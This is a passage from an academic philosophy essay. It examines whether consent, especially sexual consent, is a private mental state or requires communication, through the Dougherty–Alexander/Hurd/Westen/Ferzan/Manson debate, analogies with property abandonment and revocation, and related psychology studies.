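The reply also includes a case of failed communication, which Dougherty summarises in his 2019 answer. Jane wants to invite Jim to her pool party but doesn't want to do it herself, so she asks Ken to pass on the invitation. Ken instead tells Jim that he is not welcome, and Jim comes anyway. Alexander, Hurd and Westen think that Jim does Jane no wrong by coming. Dougherty can agree, because the case is a problem only for someone who thinks the message has to arrive. Jane expressed her decision publicly when she spoke to Ken, and Dougherty never required communication for low-stakes matters such as a party.

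### What she has decided and what he believes

Alexander, Hurd and Westen have a more original argument about the criminal law. It starts from two questions about a man who has sex with a woman. Was she willing, in whatever sense consent requires? And did he believe that she was? If we leave communication out for the moment, the mental-state view gives these verdicts:

| | He thinks she is willing | He thinks she is unwilling |
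|---|---|---|
| **She is willing** | No wrong, and he is not culpable | No wrong, but he is culpable and may be guilty of an attempt |
| **She is unwilling** | Wrong, but he is not culpable if he had good reason for his belief | Wrong, and he is culpable |

The verdicts on wrongdoing and culpability come apart when he is mistaken about her.

If she is unwilling and he has good reason to think she is willing, he is like a driver who runs someone over by accident. Some reformers would protect him by counting anything that reasonably looks like consent as consent. Ferzan thinks this is unnecessary, because the law can protect him through its rules about guilty minds and still treat the woman as not having consented.

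If a woman is secretly willing and the man thinks she is not, he has not had sex without her consent. But he has tried to, like someone who shoots at a dead man he believes is alive, and the law can punish an attempt that could not have succeeded. Ferzan uses this point to answer people who fear that the mental-state view would let such a man go free, since prosecutors could charge him with attempt without any change to the definition of consent. American judges considered a victim's undisclosed willingness in *People v. Bink*. Ferzan also thinks the law should punish attempts as severely as completed crimes, so on her view the woman's secret willingness would not reduce his punishment.

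Anyone who thinks a completed crime deserves a heavier sentence must say that the man was lucky. Even a heavy sentence for an attempt punishes him for what he was prepared to do to the woman, not for violating her right. A mental-state theorist thinks this is accurate. Keiser, who argued that gambling with someone's rights can itself wrong them, would say this account leaves out a complaint the woman can make on her own behalf.

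### Adding communication

Dougherty's view requires us to ask a third question, whether she communicated her willingness. The answer to this question matters to him even when both people know perfectly well what she wants. For a high-stakes act, the two sides say the following about whether the man wrongs her:

| The woman | Mental-state view | Dougherty's view |
|---|---|---|
| Is willing and says so | No wrong | No wrong |
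| Is willing and says nothing | No wrong | Wrong |
| Is unwilling but says yes | Wrong | Wrong |
| Is unwilling and says nothing | Wrong | Wrong |

The two views differ only about the woman who is willing and says nothing. (A theorist who thought behaviour alone was enough for consent would also disagree with both about the woman who says yes without being willing.) On the mental-state view, communication still matters a great deal in practice as evidence, because it is usually how the man finds out what she has decided.

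The disagreement extends to blame. On either view, a man is culpable if he goes ahead believing that a requirement for consent hasn't been met. So if he believes she is willing but knows she hasn't said so, he isn't culpable on the mental-state view but seems to be on Dougherty's.

Alexander, Hurd and Westen argue that Dougherty's view has another consequence, which they think may be even worse for him. Suppose a woman tells her boyfriend on Monday that she would like to have sex on Friday, and by Friday he has forgotten the conversation. He can tell she is willing, but he believes she has never said so. If consent requires communication, nothing is wrong with what he does on Friday, but he appears to be attempting sex without consent. This sounds absurd to anyone who thinks willingness is enough. Dougherty replies that it is not absurd if communication is required, since the boyfriend then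 believes a necessary part of consent is missing. Dougherty is right that the example adds nothing to the original disagreement.

### Sue, Teresa and Sara

The main example in the reply, which Dougherty calls *Wanted Sex*, is about a woman who hides her willingness. Sue wants Sam to have sex with her, but she is afraid that if she shows it, he will think less of her and will not want a lasting relationship. She resists his advances with some force at every step. He carries on and they have sex, and Sue is delighted. Alexander, Hurd and Westen say that Sam acted culpably if he thought there was a significant risk that she was not consenting, and that it might be right to punish him for an attempt. But they deny that he wronged her.

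They compare this with a case Dougherty calls *Unwanted Sex*. Teresa is not willing to have sex with Tony and does nothing to suggest that she is. Tony realises this and has sex with her anyway. Nobody in the dispute doubts that he wrongs her gravely and is to blame for it.

Suppose Sam believed, correctly, that Sue was willing. According to the reply, the law should find that he did no wrong and is not culpable. But Dougherty's view seems to require treating him like Tony. If consent is both an attitude and a communication, neither woman consented. Both men knew there had been no communication, so both knowingly had sex without consent. The reply concludes that Dougherty's view makes Sam as culpable as Tony, and calls this "a quite problematic conclusion".

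*Wanted Sex* is a poor case for making this point, for two reasons. First, Sue wants the sex, but neither Hurd nor Alexander thinks that wanting is consenting. On Alexander's account, she must also have given up her objection, and we aren't told whether she has. Second, even if Sam sincerely believed that Sue was willing, her resistance gave him strong reason to think she wasn't. Ferzan quotes a definition of Hurd's on which a person can be culpable for failing to infer from the available evidence that he will do something wrongful. The spirit of that definition counts against Sam, who ignored the evidence and happened to be right. A table that records only what he believed makes him look less culpable than he was.

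Dougherty sees that Sue's resistance may distract readers from the argument, so he offers his opponents a better case, which he calls *Omission*. Sid and Sara are sexually inexperienced. Each intends to have sex if the other does too, and each intends to give up any moral complaint about it. This meets both Hurd's requirement of an intention and Alexander's requirement of a waiver. But they are both too shy to say anything. Sid assumes Sara would refuse out loud if she were unwilling, so he believes she is willing, and they have sex.

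Dougherty's view implies that this was not consensual, because Sara did nothing to indicate her willingness, and not protesting is too ambiguous to count. Yet it would be hard to put Sid in the same class as Tony, and Dougherty admits that there would be reason to reject his view if it did so.

*Omission* is a narrower case than it sounds. Two people who have sex usually do things that show they are willing, such as undressing or pulling the other person closer, and Dougherty could accept some of this as communication. The case therefore tests his view only if Sara stays passive throughout. Sid's assumption then looks riskier. *Assessing the Within-Person Variability of Internal and External Sexual Consent*, a study of how feelings of willingness relate to behavior, found that people communicated more actively in encounters where they felt more willing. It also cites earlier research in which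 not resisting, or not saying no, was not associated with feeling willing. So Sara's passivity gave Sid very little evidence that she was willing. If he had no other grounds for his belief, what he did was impermissible on the evidence, and a mental-state theorist can say so without agreeing that he violated her right.

### How wrong it was

In his 2019 answer, Dougherty separates whether someone acted impermissibly from how bad the act was. An act is either permissible or not, but some impermissible acts are worse than others. In his example, Bert steals a pear and Ernie murders an innocent person. Both act impermissibly and are culpable, but Bert is culpable for something much less serious.

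Dougherty says that Sid and Tony both acted impermissibly, since neither woman had shown that she consented. But he thinks that sex without consent is much worse when it is also against the other person's will. Sid can therefore be culpable for a lesser wrong than Tony's.

This answers the charge, because the argument in the reply shows that Sid and Tony both knowingly did something Dougherty's view forbids, and two people can do that without being equally guilty. This is no more a problem for his view than forbidding both shoplifting and murder is for a legal system.

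Dougherty describes two ways the law could reflect the difference. It could punish Tony but not Sid, just as it doesn't punish most broken promises. Or it could have two offences, a serious one for sex without the other person's willingness and a lesser one, with a lighter sentence, for sex without any communicated agreement. The second option loosely follows a draft revision of the Model Penal Code, an influential model for American criminal law, which would have made sex without communicated agreement a misdemeanour. The American Law Institute, which writes the code, decided against that offence in 2016. Dougherty doesn't say which option is better, because he thinks philosophers can't settle it alone.

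Having two offences would also partly answer an objection Ferzan raised in 2016. She complained that if the law requires people to express consent, a man who knows that a woman is unwilling and a man who carelessly misreads her break the same rule. A separate offence for sex without willingness would let courts distinguish them. But it would not answer her worry about blameless defendants. If Sid had excellent grounds for believing that Sara was willing, and he was right, he would still be guilty of the lesser offence. As a compromise, Ferzan suggests that a defendant should have a defence if he honestly believed, or honestly and reasonably believed, that the other person had made the inner choice. This would protect Sid, but it would make the rule about willingness again.

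### How much Dougherty concedes

To treat Sid more leniently than Tony, Dougherty has to admit that the gravest sexual offences occur only when the other person is inwardly unwilling, so a lack of communication is not enough. He accepts that this is awkward for two slogans a university might use together, that consent is affirmative consent and that sex without consent is rape. If "consent" means the same thing in both, together they imply that Sid is a rapist. Dougherty thinks the first slogan is true only of consent as behaviour and the second only of consent as a state of mind.

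This concedes a lot about the criminal law. Ferzan had asked whether the main wrong in rape is the disrespect of going ahead without asking or the crossing of a boundary without the other person's willingness. For the most serious offence, Dougherty now agrees with her that it is the second. Ferzan and Westen, both mental-state theorists, have also moved towards his position. In *How to Think Like a Lawyer About Rape* (2017), they argue that one conception of consent better captures the harm of rape but that others may protect victims better. A legislature could write much the same statute whichever of the three it followed.

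Dougherty does not concede that Sid acted permissibly. Tony did something far worse, but that alone cannot show that Sid's act was permissible. A stranger who walks into someone's house uninvited does less wrong than one who pushes past the owner as she tries to shut the door, but the first still had no permission to come in.

The concession also makes his position harder to defend. Once Dougherty has set aside everything that makes Tony's act terrible, he has to say what wrong Sid did to Sara. She was not touched against her will, and she had privately given up any complaint. Sid's remaining fault seems to be that he went ahead without being entitled to feel sure she was willing, which mental-state theorists already call culpability. To show that Sid also violated a right of Sara's, Dougherty has to return to his argument that consent can't serve its purpose unless both people know about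 it. The concession doesn't undermine that argument, but it makes him rely on it much more.

He may also have conceded more than he needed to. *Omission* shows at most that sex with a willing person who says nothing is not among the worst offences, but Dougherty's conclusion covers every willing person, including Sue, who fought back. Someone could agree with him about Sid and still think that forcing sex on a person who refuses is among the worst wrongs, even if that person is secretly willing.

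The concession also depends on the distinction between wrongdoing and culpability. A woman might say yes without being willing, and give no hint of it. The man who believes her has sex with an unwilling person, which on Dougherty's scheme is the more serious kind of wrong, yet nobody would want to punish him. So Dougherty, like his opponents, has to say that a person can commit a serious wrong without being to blame, and that punishment depends on a guilty mind.

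### Conflicting reactions and missing experiments

In 2015, Dougherty tried to stop the dispute from depending on cases. Philosophers had been inventing stories about people who silently decide to consent, reporting what seemed obviously true about them, and drawing opposite conclusions from similar stories, sometimes even from the same one. He concluded that people could reasonably disagree about such cases and that another example was unlikely to help. This fairly describes what happened with *Wanted Sex*, but *Omission* has been more useful because he uses it to work out what his view implies instead of asking readers for their reactions.

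There seems to be no published experiment that directly tests whether lay people, who have no theory to defend, count silent willingness as consent. Psychologists came late to the subject. Medical Xpress (2021) reports that the social psychologist Vanessa Bohns searched five important psychology journals, with no limit on dates, for articles with "consent" in the title or keywords. She found five, though she added that many psychologists do study consent.

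The nearest experiments are about deception. Sommers, in *Commonsense Consent* (2020), gave each of 101 American participants one of two stories about Sophia, who is about to have an ankle operation and wants her surgeon to correct a bunion at the same time, but only if her insurance will pay. In one story the surgeon truthfully tells her that it won't, and she refuses. In the other he lies and she agrees. In both he performs the extra operation while she is unconscious. Participants rated how far Sophia had consented on a scale from 0 to 100. The average rating was 8 when she refused and 42 when he tricked her into agreeing.

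Sophia wanted her bunion fixed in both stories, and almost nobody thought that her wish was enough. This isn't clear evidence against the mental-state view, because her decision changed along with her words. She had decided against the operation in the story where she refused it, and in favour of it in the story where she agreed. The result therefore doesn't show whether her decision or her words mattered to participants.

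In another experiment, Sommers gave each of 152 participants one of three stories in which a woman agrees to sex because of a lie. When the man lied about being married, the average consent rating was 79. When he lied about his HIV status, it was 46. When he was really her boyfriend's twin brother, it was 26, and most participants called the sex rape. The woman was just as eager in the twin story as in the others, so Sommers rejects the idea that ordinary people equate consent with wholeheartedly wanting something at the time. Hurd could accept this result too, because the woman in the twin story, like the woman who mistakes a stranger for Robert Redford, chose sex with one man and had it with another.

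Later studies also leave the silent person out. *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation* (2023) again examines which lies defeat consent. Ethical Psychology, a blog, quotes a paper whose experimenters kept the spoken "yes" the same but varied whether the speaker could decide autonomously. Participants were less inclined to accept consent from speakers who could not. This suggests that the word alone isn't enough for them, but it favours neither side of the philosophical dispute, since everyone in it requires competence. Garzón, Suárez and Hannikainen (2025), in *Agency, desire, and the conceptual representation of consent*, tested 1,232 people on what someone conveys by expressing consent. They found that it typically conveys acceptance of an act as a means to something else, such as getting well, and that people reject this as an adequate standard for sex. They did not ask what happens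 when nothing is expressed.

Some evidence points towards the mental-state view. In *The Effect of Passively Viewing a Consent Campaign Video* (2020), participants read scenarios about sex and explained why they thought each was consensual or not. They often said that a scenario the researchers had written as non-consensual was consensual because the person had wanted it. The researchers thought this might show a poor understanding of consent. It might also show that some people think an inner state is enough for consent. But participants gave these explanations in their own words, some also counted "giving in" as consent, and wanting is different from deciding.

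Surveys about signs of consent are also hard to interpret. *Beliefs and Violent Behavior in Interpersonal Relationships of Young Adults*, a systematic review, describes a survey in which King and colleagues asked 550 people whether various combinations of non-verbal behaviour indicated consent to sex. Of the women, 43.1% answered "definitely not" to every combination, compared with 20.3% of the men. These women may have thought that consent has to be spoken, or that it is a state of mind that gestures do not reliably reveal. In another survey in the same review, 16.2% of the 185 participants said that consenting is "saying yes to sex".

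*Sexual Consent Across Diverse Behaviors and Contexts* defines sexual consent as a person's voluntary, sober and conscious willingness, and treats communication as separate. This is close to the mental-state view, but some researchers who measure consent adopt the definition so that they can measure feelings and signals independently. The feelings they measure include arousal and a sense of safety, which neither Hurd nor Alexander would count as a choice.

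A direct test would need four versions of one story, in which a woman is either willing or unwilling and either says yes or says nothing. Participants would have to read that she has decided, or they might take willingness to mean desire. They would also need to answer separately whether the man wronged her and whether he is to blame. Sommers's data give some reason to think people can separate such questions, since how badly participants thought someone had behaved did not significantly predict whether they thought the other person had consented.

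## Abandoned property and silent changes of mind, 2014 to 2019

Alexander and Ferzan thought ownership of unwanted things was a clear example of a right that people can give up silently. If someone can stop owning a bicycle just by deciding that she is finished with it, perhaps Jane can let Jim into her pool in the same way.

### Jane's lawn mower

In a passage that Dougherty quotes in full, Alexander imagines that Jane is tired of her unreliable lawn mower. She leaves it in her driveway, intending never to reclaim it, and Jim takes it. Alexander says Jim has not stolen it, because by then it belonged to nobody, and he became its owner by taking it for himself. If Jane often leaves the mower in the driveway, and Jim therefore thinks it is still hers, he is culpable and has attempted theft, but he is still not a thief. Alexander concludes that abandonment is essentially a mental state, that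 outward acts can only be signs of it, and that the same is true of consent.

The example is weaker than it looks because Jane left the mower in her driveway, where anyone could take it. She often leaves it there without giving it up, so leaving it there can't be enough to abandon it, and her intention must matter. But someone who thinks that abandonment requires both the intention and an act of this kind can agree with everything Alexander says about Jim. The two views differ if the mower is in a locked shed, Jane decides in bed that she is finished with it, and a burglar takes it an hour later. If her decision alone was enough, he broke into her shed but did not steal her mower. Alexander could accept this and add that the burglar is guilty of attempted theft, but many people would call him a thief.

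Ferzan says that an owner who chooses to leave her bicycle unclaimed gives up her right to it, even if she says or does nothing to show it, though she concedes that this is harder when the bicycle is on the owner's own land. She thinks people should have this power because their lives would be "quite encumbered" if they could not choose to cut their ties with things they no longer want. Like abandonment, consent serves autonomy, by letting people decide who may cross their boundaries, so she expects it to work in the same way.

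Ferzan uses the comparison with abandonment in two ways. To answer Dougherty's analogy with promises, she needs only one example of a normative power that people can exercise silently, since that would show that such powers don't always require communication. To support the mental-state view, she also needs a reason to think that consent resembles abandonment more than promising. Autonomy can't be that reason, as Renzo points out, because Ferzan thinks the power to promise also rests on autonomy. She adds that the mental-state view matches people's own experience of when someone has wronged them. That may be so, but it is direct evidence about consent and doesn't depend on the comparison with abandonment.

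The argument therefore has a premise, that people can abandon property by an inner choice alone, and an inference from abandonment to consent. Dougherty disputes both, while Manson disputes only the inference.

### Harriet's scarf

Dougherty's main objection to the premise uses a story about a scarf. Harriet leaves her scarf at Ian's party, and he messages her to let her know. She decides that it isn't worth the journey and that she will abandon it, so she doesn't reply. Later she thinks she was being lazy and writes to Ian to arrange a time to collect it. Dougherty thinks she is claiming her own scarf, not asking Ian for a gift. But abandonment is final, and a person who has abandoned something has no more right to it than anyone else. If Harriet's decision had been enough to abandon the scarf, it would no longer have been hers when she wrote.

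Alexander could reply that Harriet never abandoned the scarf. Deciding that it isn't worth a bus ride is different from intending never to claim it again, and her reason fits the first at least as well as the second. We can remove this doubt by supposing that Harriet tells herself, "I'm finished with that scarf, and anyone can have it." Before she changes her mind, another guest, Nora, takes it home from Ian's flat. Nora may keep it on the mental-state view of abandonment, but on Dougherty's view she has to give it back if Harriet asks. Dougherty's answer still seems better, because it is odd that Harriet could lose her claim to the scarf for good just by having a private thought. But his answer is less obviously right than in his original story, since Harriet would be asking for something that she was happy for Nora to have when Nora took it.

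Dougherty also uses the scarf to answer Ferzan's point about autonomy. If a decision were enough to abandon the scarf, Harriet would lose the chance to reverse it, so she would have less control over what she owns. Requiring some outward sign burdens her very little, because the scarf isn't in her way and she need not tell everyone that she has given it up. On the version of the behavioural view that Dougherty sketches, she gives this sign if she leaves the scarf unclaimed for long enough, when one could reasonably expect her to claim it.

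This last part makes his view easier to accept, but it also brings the two sides closer together. Dougherty said that not protesting was too ambiguous to count as consent in his story about Sid and Sara. Months of silence after Ian's message are less ambiguous, and less is at stake, so he can treat the cases differently. But if Jane watches Jim swim every day for a summer without objecting, her silence might count as consent for the same reason.

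### What property law requires

Dougherty's next objection to the premise comes from the law. Ferzan herself reports that American law requires both an intention to abandon property and an act of relinquishment. She regards the requirement of an act as a precaution against disputes about evidence. The law often uses such rules, as when it forbids sex with anyone under sixteen instead of testing each person's capacity to consent. Dougherty finds it simpler to treat the act as part of abandonment itself, and thinks Ferzan has given no good reason to prefer her reading.

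The legal rule alone can't settle this, because a legislature would have reason to write it on either reading. But Dougherty also argues that the rule may settle the moral question, because he thinks property rules are at least partly conventional, meaning that a society's laws and customs help determine who owns what. Someone who picks berries from a thorny bush may have a claim to them even without laws, but it is harder to believe that morality alone determines who inherits from a person who dies without a will. Abandonment looks more like inheritance, since the law has many detailed rules about it and treats land differently from movable goods. If convention determines how people abandon things, and our conventions require an act, then in our society deciding to abandon something is not enough.

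Dougherty then uses the same point to challenge the inference from abandonment to sexual consent. Many people find it implausible that rights over one's own body depend much on convention. A society can decide how long someone may leave a scarf before losing ownership of it, but it can't decide in the same way when it is permissible to have sex with her. If they are right, we could learn little about sexual consent even from a correct account of abandonment. Dougherty acknowledges that some philosophers disagree, including Owens, who thinks that sexual rights are conventional to a significant degree.

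If this objection succeeds, it also weakens some of Dougherty's own evidence. His analogy between promising and consent relied on Paula lending Tim her car and letting him stay in her house, which are both permissions to use property. He can still appeal to the purpose of sexual consent, but he can't use those examples as easily. The example of Jane's pool has the same problem, because it also concerns the use of property. Dougherty suggests that a single account might not be right for every kind of consent in every society, and that one might have to read the statutes to find out whether strangers may cross a landowner's fields without any sign from her. Whether Jane's silent decision lets Jim swim could then depend on where they live, while the answer about sex would be the same everywhere.

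### Giving up a bag and letting someone borrow it

In *Permissive consent*, Manson describes someone who has left her bag at the airport and decides that she can't be bothered to go back for it. A mental-state theorist will say that a stranger who then takes it does not wrong her. Manson does not deny this, but he argues that it fails to show that consent is a state of mind. She has given up her right to the bag in general, whereas consent permits particular people to do particular things. If she instead lets a friend borrow the bag for a weekend, she keeps her right against everyone else, and the friend may not sell it.

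The difference in scope is real, but it isn't clear why it should matter. If the owner can silently free everyone from the duty to leave her bag alone, it is strange that she can't silently free one friend from part of it. Manson argues that consent is meant to change the reasons of specific people, which he thinks a person can't do in her mind alone. That would explain why the inference from abandonment to consent fails, but it comes from his own theory of consent, so the difference in scope by itself gives little reason to reject the inference.

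A better reason to doubt the inference is that people can usually take consent back. Harriet's decision seems too hasty to make her lose the scarf because, if it counted, she could not undo it. If Jane silently decides to let Jim swim, she can silently change her mind an hour later and lose nothing, provided he hasn't swum before then. The scarf case is therefore good evidence against silent abandonment but much weaker evidence against silent consent. A mental-state theorist could concede the lawn mower case and still hold that Jane's silent decision gives Jim permission to swim.

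Renzo thinks both sides should stop arguing by analogy, because modelling consent on abandonment already assumes that people can give it silently, and modelling it on promising assumes that they can't. This is slightly too harsh on Ferzan, who argued only that a normative power might work without communication. But she needs an undisputed example of such a power, and the case of Harriet's scarf put abandonment in dispute.

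### Saying yes and silently changing one's mind

If an inner choice is enough to give consent, an inner choice should presumably be enough to end it. Suppose a woman says yes to sex and means it. Partway through, she decides she no longer wants to allow it, but she says nothing and does nothing that an attentive partner would notice, and he carries on.

In *Can Consent be Irrevocable?*, the philosopher Angela Sun argues that consent is valid only if the person can revoke it. In her example, Jessica wants Clayton to push her off a cliff even if she changes her mind about jumping, and Sun thinks he wrongs her by doing so. Sun's view leaves open whether Jessica has to tell Clayton that she has changed her mind.

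On the mental-state view, the woman's consent ended when she made her decision. From then on her partner wrongs her, but he is not culpable as long as he reasonably believes that she is still willing. Ferzan says something similar about the man who wakes to find a woman touching him. If he does not want it but is too panicked to speak or move, she still wrongs him.

This lets the woman in the first example say truthfully that something happened to her without her consent, and she can say it without calling her partner a criminal. It also gives him a reason to apologise when he finds out. For Alexander, though, not every change of feeling would end consent. If consent is a waiver, she has to take back her permission, and she hasn't done that if she merely stops enjoying herself and decides to carry on. On Westen's broader definition, her partner's permission is less secure because it might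 end as soon as her preference changes.

Bolinger thinks a conscientious partner wants to avoid doing wrong as well as avoid blame. She imagines a world without consent, in which an operation is permissible only if the patient really wants it. Arnold asks Beth to perform surgery that would probably improve his life. If he discovers during the operation that he never wanted it, Beth has seriously wronged him and may owe him compensation, even though nobody could blame her. She might reasonably refuse to take the risk, which would leave Arnold without a surgeon. Bolinger thinks the mental-state view leaves Beth in a similar position, since nothing Arnold says or signs can guarantee that he has the right attitude. Allowing him to withdraw consent silently would add to the risk, because his attitude might change after she had started.

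Renzo, who defends a modified mental-state view, tries to limit this risk. He thinks people can revoke consent by forming the right mental state, but not while they intentionally mislead the other person about it. If someone no longer wants to lend her car but deliberately lets her friend go on thinking he may take it, she forfeits her claim that he leave it alone. Otherwise she could turn him into a wrongdoer just by misleading him. This condition deals well with people who deceive others on purpose, but it doesn't cover the woman who changes her mind and can't bring herself to say so, because she isn't trying to mislead anyone. Renzo still has to say that her partner does wrong without knowing it.

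Withdrawing consent raises a further difficulty for mental-state theorists who rely on the contrast between promises, which create duties, and consent, which cancels them. Withdrawal puts the other person under a duty again. Manson compares the power to withdraw consent to the power to command, and nobody can give a command by thinking it. If creating a duty requires communication, Jane can silently consent to Jim using her pool but can't silently withdraw that consent, and when the woman changes her mind without speaking, her partner still has her permission. Few mental-state theorists would want to say that. They could reply that withdrawal creates no new duty. Jim always had a general duty not to use other people's pools without their consent, and Jane has only stopped making an exception for him. This reply is reasonable, but it means that creating and cancelling duties are less sharply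 opposed than the contrast with promises suggested.

In Bolinger's own view, communicated consent lasts until the person cancels it, so the partner of the woman who silently changes her mind does not violate her right. But cancelling need not involve words. Bolinger holds that an apparent yes gives no permission if the other person's best available evidence undermines it, so if the woman goes rigid or starts to cry, her partner can no longer rely on what she said earlier. Bolinger also holds that a signal can count as consent only if people can generally avoid giving it without undue burden. A similar condition could naturally apply to cancelling, so that a woman too frightened to speak would not have to bear the consequences of her silence. But her partner might then wrong her without being able to tell, which is what Bolinger wanted to prevent.

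Even Bolinger has to allow some blameless wrongs. In one of her cases, a nurse hands a doctor a consent form and says he saw the patient sign it, but because of a mix-up, the patient never did. The doctor is not to blame for operating, yet she wrongs the patient and owes him compensation. For Bolinger, the difference is that this patient did nothing to cause the mistake, whereas someone who says yes and doesn't take it back is partly responsible for it.

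Theorists who, like Dougherty, require both an inner choice and an expression of it could say that consent ends as soon as either is missing. The woman's silent change of mind would then end her consent, and these theorists would face the same worry about surgeons as Alexander does. Or they could say that she needs both only when she gives consent, and that it then lasts until she expresses a change of mind.

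### Making up one's mind in private

According to Dougherty, people who are thinking of making a promise or abandoning something are free to change their minds until they indicate what they have decided. If consent works in the same way, Jane can decide to let Jim swim, think better of it and decide again, and his duties stay the same throughout. The mental-state view takes away some of this freedom, but it lets her change her mind silently after she has spoken. Bolinger's view does the reverse:

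| What Jane does | Mental-state view | Bolinger's view, if consent requires communication |
|---|---|---|
| Decides to let Jim swim, tells nobody, then decides against it | Jim has permission between the two decisions | Jim never has permission |
| Tells Jim he may swim and means it, then silently decides against it | Jim loses his permission when she changes her mind | Jim keeps his permission until she cancels it |

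In the first row, Jane loses little under the mental-state view. She can't complain if Jim swims between her two decisions, but she was willing at the time. A woman loses more if she decides over dinner to sleep with a man, expecting to tell him later, and he touches her before she has said anything, because she may have wanted to leave the question open until she spoke. A mental-state theorist can say that she had decided only to give permission later and had not yet given it. Manson makes this distinction when he says that deciding to forgo an objection is not yet consenting, just as deciding to give an order is not yet giving one.

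Behavioural theorists can say that consent begins when the woman speaks or reaches for the man's hand, but mental-state theorists have to find a similar moment in her mind, when "I'm going to let him" becomes "he may". There may be such a moment, since people can tell the difference between planning to forgive someone and having forgiven him. But even the woman may find it hard to identify that moment, and the man's duty depends on it.

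## Objections from what consent is for, 2003 to the present

Jane's decision to let Jim swim happened only in her head. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer thought that such a decision was not enough for consent, and that she also had to do something. In *Consent to Sexual Relations* (2003), he argued that consent changes what other people have reason to do, and that it is hard to see how one person's mental state could do this by itself. Manson quotes the passage in *Permissive consent*, but thinks that mental-state theorists have an answer to it.

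Alexander answers that Jim's ignorance affects whether he is to blame, but what he owes Jane depends on her choice alone. He adds that although people usually have good practical reasons to announce their choices, the announcement does not make the act permissible. For example, a patient who wants an operation should tell her surgeon she agrees, because he won't operate until she does.

In *Consent and Normativity*, Kent Hurtig supports the first part with examples of duties that change without anyone noticing. People owe their close friends special concern. If Jim's best friend betrays him and feels no remorse, Jim no longer owes him that concern, even if Jim hasn't found out. A legislature can likewise give people rights they have never heard of. Hurtig is right that a person's duty can end without his knowledge. But the friend and the legislature both did something, so neither example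 shows that a decision can end a duty by itself. Critics of the mental-state view have tried to show that a decision alone can't end a duty by asking what consent is for, or what a person is trying to achieve by giving it.

### An insincere yes and an insincere no

Manson ascribes two claims to the mental-state view. The *completeness thesis* is that a person's performing the right mental act is enough to change what others may do. The *independence thesis* is that this act and the outward behaviour can each occur without the other. If both are true, people can say yes without consenting and say no while consenting, and Manson gives an example of each.

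In Manson's case BOSS, a woman has bought a vintage motorcycle that she believes doesn't work. Her boss asks to come round and ride it. She would refuse if she thought it worked, but she wants to please her boss, so she says yes and plans to look surprised when it won't start. It does start, and the boss rides off. Manson thinks the boss does her no wrong. But she believed there would be no ride, so she never gave up her objection to one, and the mental-state view therefore seems to imply that the boss wronged her.

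In SUITOR, a woman has decided to let a suitor kiss her hand. When he asks, she notices a much wealthier suitor watching. She doesn't want to put the wealthier man off, so she says "No, you may not", planning to tell the first man the truth when they are alone. He kisses her hand anyway. Manson thinks the first suitor wrongs her, and that it isn't enough to say he is blameworthy.

An anonymous reviewer of Manson's article thought that the mental-state view could deal with both cases. Alexander, Hurd and Westen would say that the suitor, like Sam, who ignored Sue's resistance, is culpable but violates no right. They could also question whether the woman waived her objection to being kissed in front of her rich admirer. She doesn't want him to know that she welcomes the kiss, and seeing it might put him off just as much as hearing her say yes, so perhaps she had decided to allow a kiss only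 in private. Manson says that she did waive her objection, but it is hard to imagine why she would.

For BOSS, the reviewer suggested that the woman consents on condition that the motorcycle works. The reviewer compared her to someone who bets on a horse because he has wrongly heard that it is sure to win, and who can't complain when he loses because he took a gamble. Manson replies by changing the story so that she has disabled the motorcycle herself. It would be very odd for her to think, "I give up my objection if it works", when her plan depends on its not working. He adds that betting supports his side, because someone who places a bet insincerely still has to pay if he loses, and betting only in one's head doesn't count as placing a bet.

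Manson is right about the conditional consent, but Renzo's rule about people who deliberately hide a change of mind supplies a better reply. The woman deliberately misled her boss, so she forfeits her complaint about the ride, even though she never consented to it. So what a person says can sometimes free others from a duty, whatever she has decided. Mental-state theorists can accept this without giving up secret consent, which requires only that an inner choice be enough to give up a claim, even if there are other ways to lose one.

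### An intention meant to be recognised

Manson doesn't want to rely only on reactions to two stories, so he also offers a theory of how consent works. He takes the main idea from the philosopher David Enoch, who distinguishes between ways of giving someone a reason. If a woman tells a friend who is holding an umbrella that the rain has stopped, her friend has a reason to put it down. But he already had reason to put it down once the rain stopped, and she has only told him that it has. A colonel who orders an attack gives his soldiers a reason that didn't exist before. Enoch calls this *robust reason-giving*, and it requires the colonel to have three connected intentions:

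1. He intends to give the soldiers a reason to attack, and communicates this to them.
2. He intends them to recognise that intention.
3. He intends their reason to depend on their recognising it.

A colonel who sends a prepared order by accident has therefore not given an order. A dictator's son with no military rank who shouts at a soldier to attack hasn't given one either. The soldier may have reason to obey because he fears the father, but the son can't put him under a duty. A colonel with authority can give the order in almost any way, such as by shouting, waving a hand or using a coded phrase, as long as he acts with these intentions.

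Manson thinks that consent works in much the same way, except that it removes a reason. Jane intends to free Jim from his duty by getting him to recognise that intention. She can intend this when she speaks, nods or opens the gate. But she can't expect him to recognise something she does only in her mind, so she can't complete an act of consent there. Manson concludes that saying yes is the act of consenting, just as saying "Attack!" is the act of giving an order, and not a report of consent that has already happened.

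The obvious objection is that orders create duties, while consent cancels them. Manson replies with a case in which the colonel takes back an order. When the colonel shouts "Stop!", he cancels a duty by getting his soldiers to recognise what he intends. Suppose instead that the colonel has decided to call off the attack but hasn't yet told anyone when a soldier runs away. It seems natural to say that the soldier disobeyed an order. If so, cancelling a duty can take more than a decision. But this may be because armies need everyone to know which orders are in force, whereas Jane and Jim have much less to coordinate.

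Manson also imagines a surgeon who receives a signed consent form, replies, "Thank you for that, I shall take that information into account", and then considers for himself whether he may operate. This is absurd because the patient's consent is supposed to settle that question. Mental-state theorists can say that her word settles it because she knows her own mind best. Manson replies that this treats her signature as evidence of her state of mind, when she signed in order to change what the surgeon may do.

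Another objection is that Manson has confused two kinds of reason. A person's *objective* reasons depend on the facts, and his *subjective* reasons depend on what he knows or believes. Jane's silent decision might change Jim's objective reasons at once, but not his subjective reasons until he found out. Manson replies that this repeats the distinction between wrongdoing and blame. He adds that consent is an attempt to change objective reasons through the other person's recognition, so separating the two kinds doesn't explain how anyone could make that attempt silently.

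Manson allows that a private change of mind can affect what wrongs someone. If a man insults a woman's religion after she has secretly lost her faith, he may no longer wrong her, although he would have done so a month earlier. Manson says that she hasn't exercised a power, because she didn't stop believing in order to change anyone's duties. This is true, but the example is awkward for him, because Jane did make her decision in order to free Jim. If an unintended change of mind can free someone from a duty, it would be strange if an intended one could not. Manson could insist that Jane's decision isn't "consent" in his sense. Mental-state theorists could accept his use of the word, since their main claim is that Jim did not violate her right.

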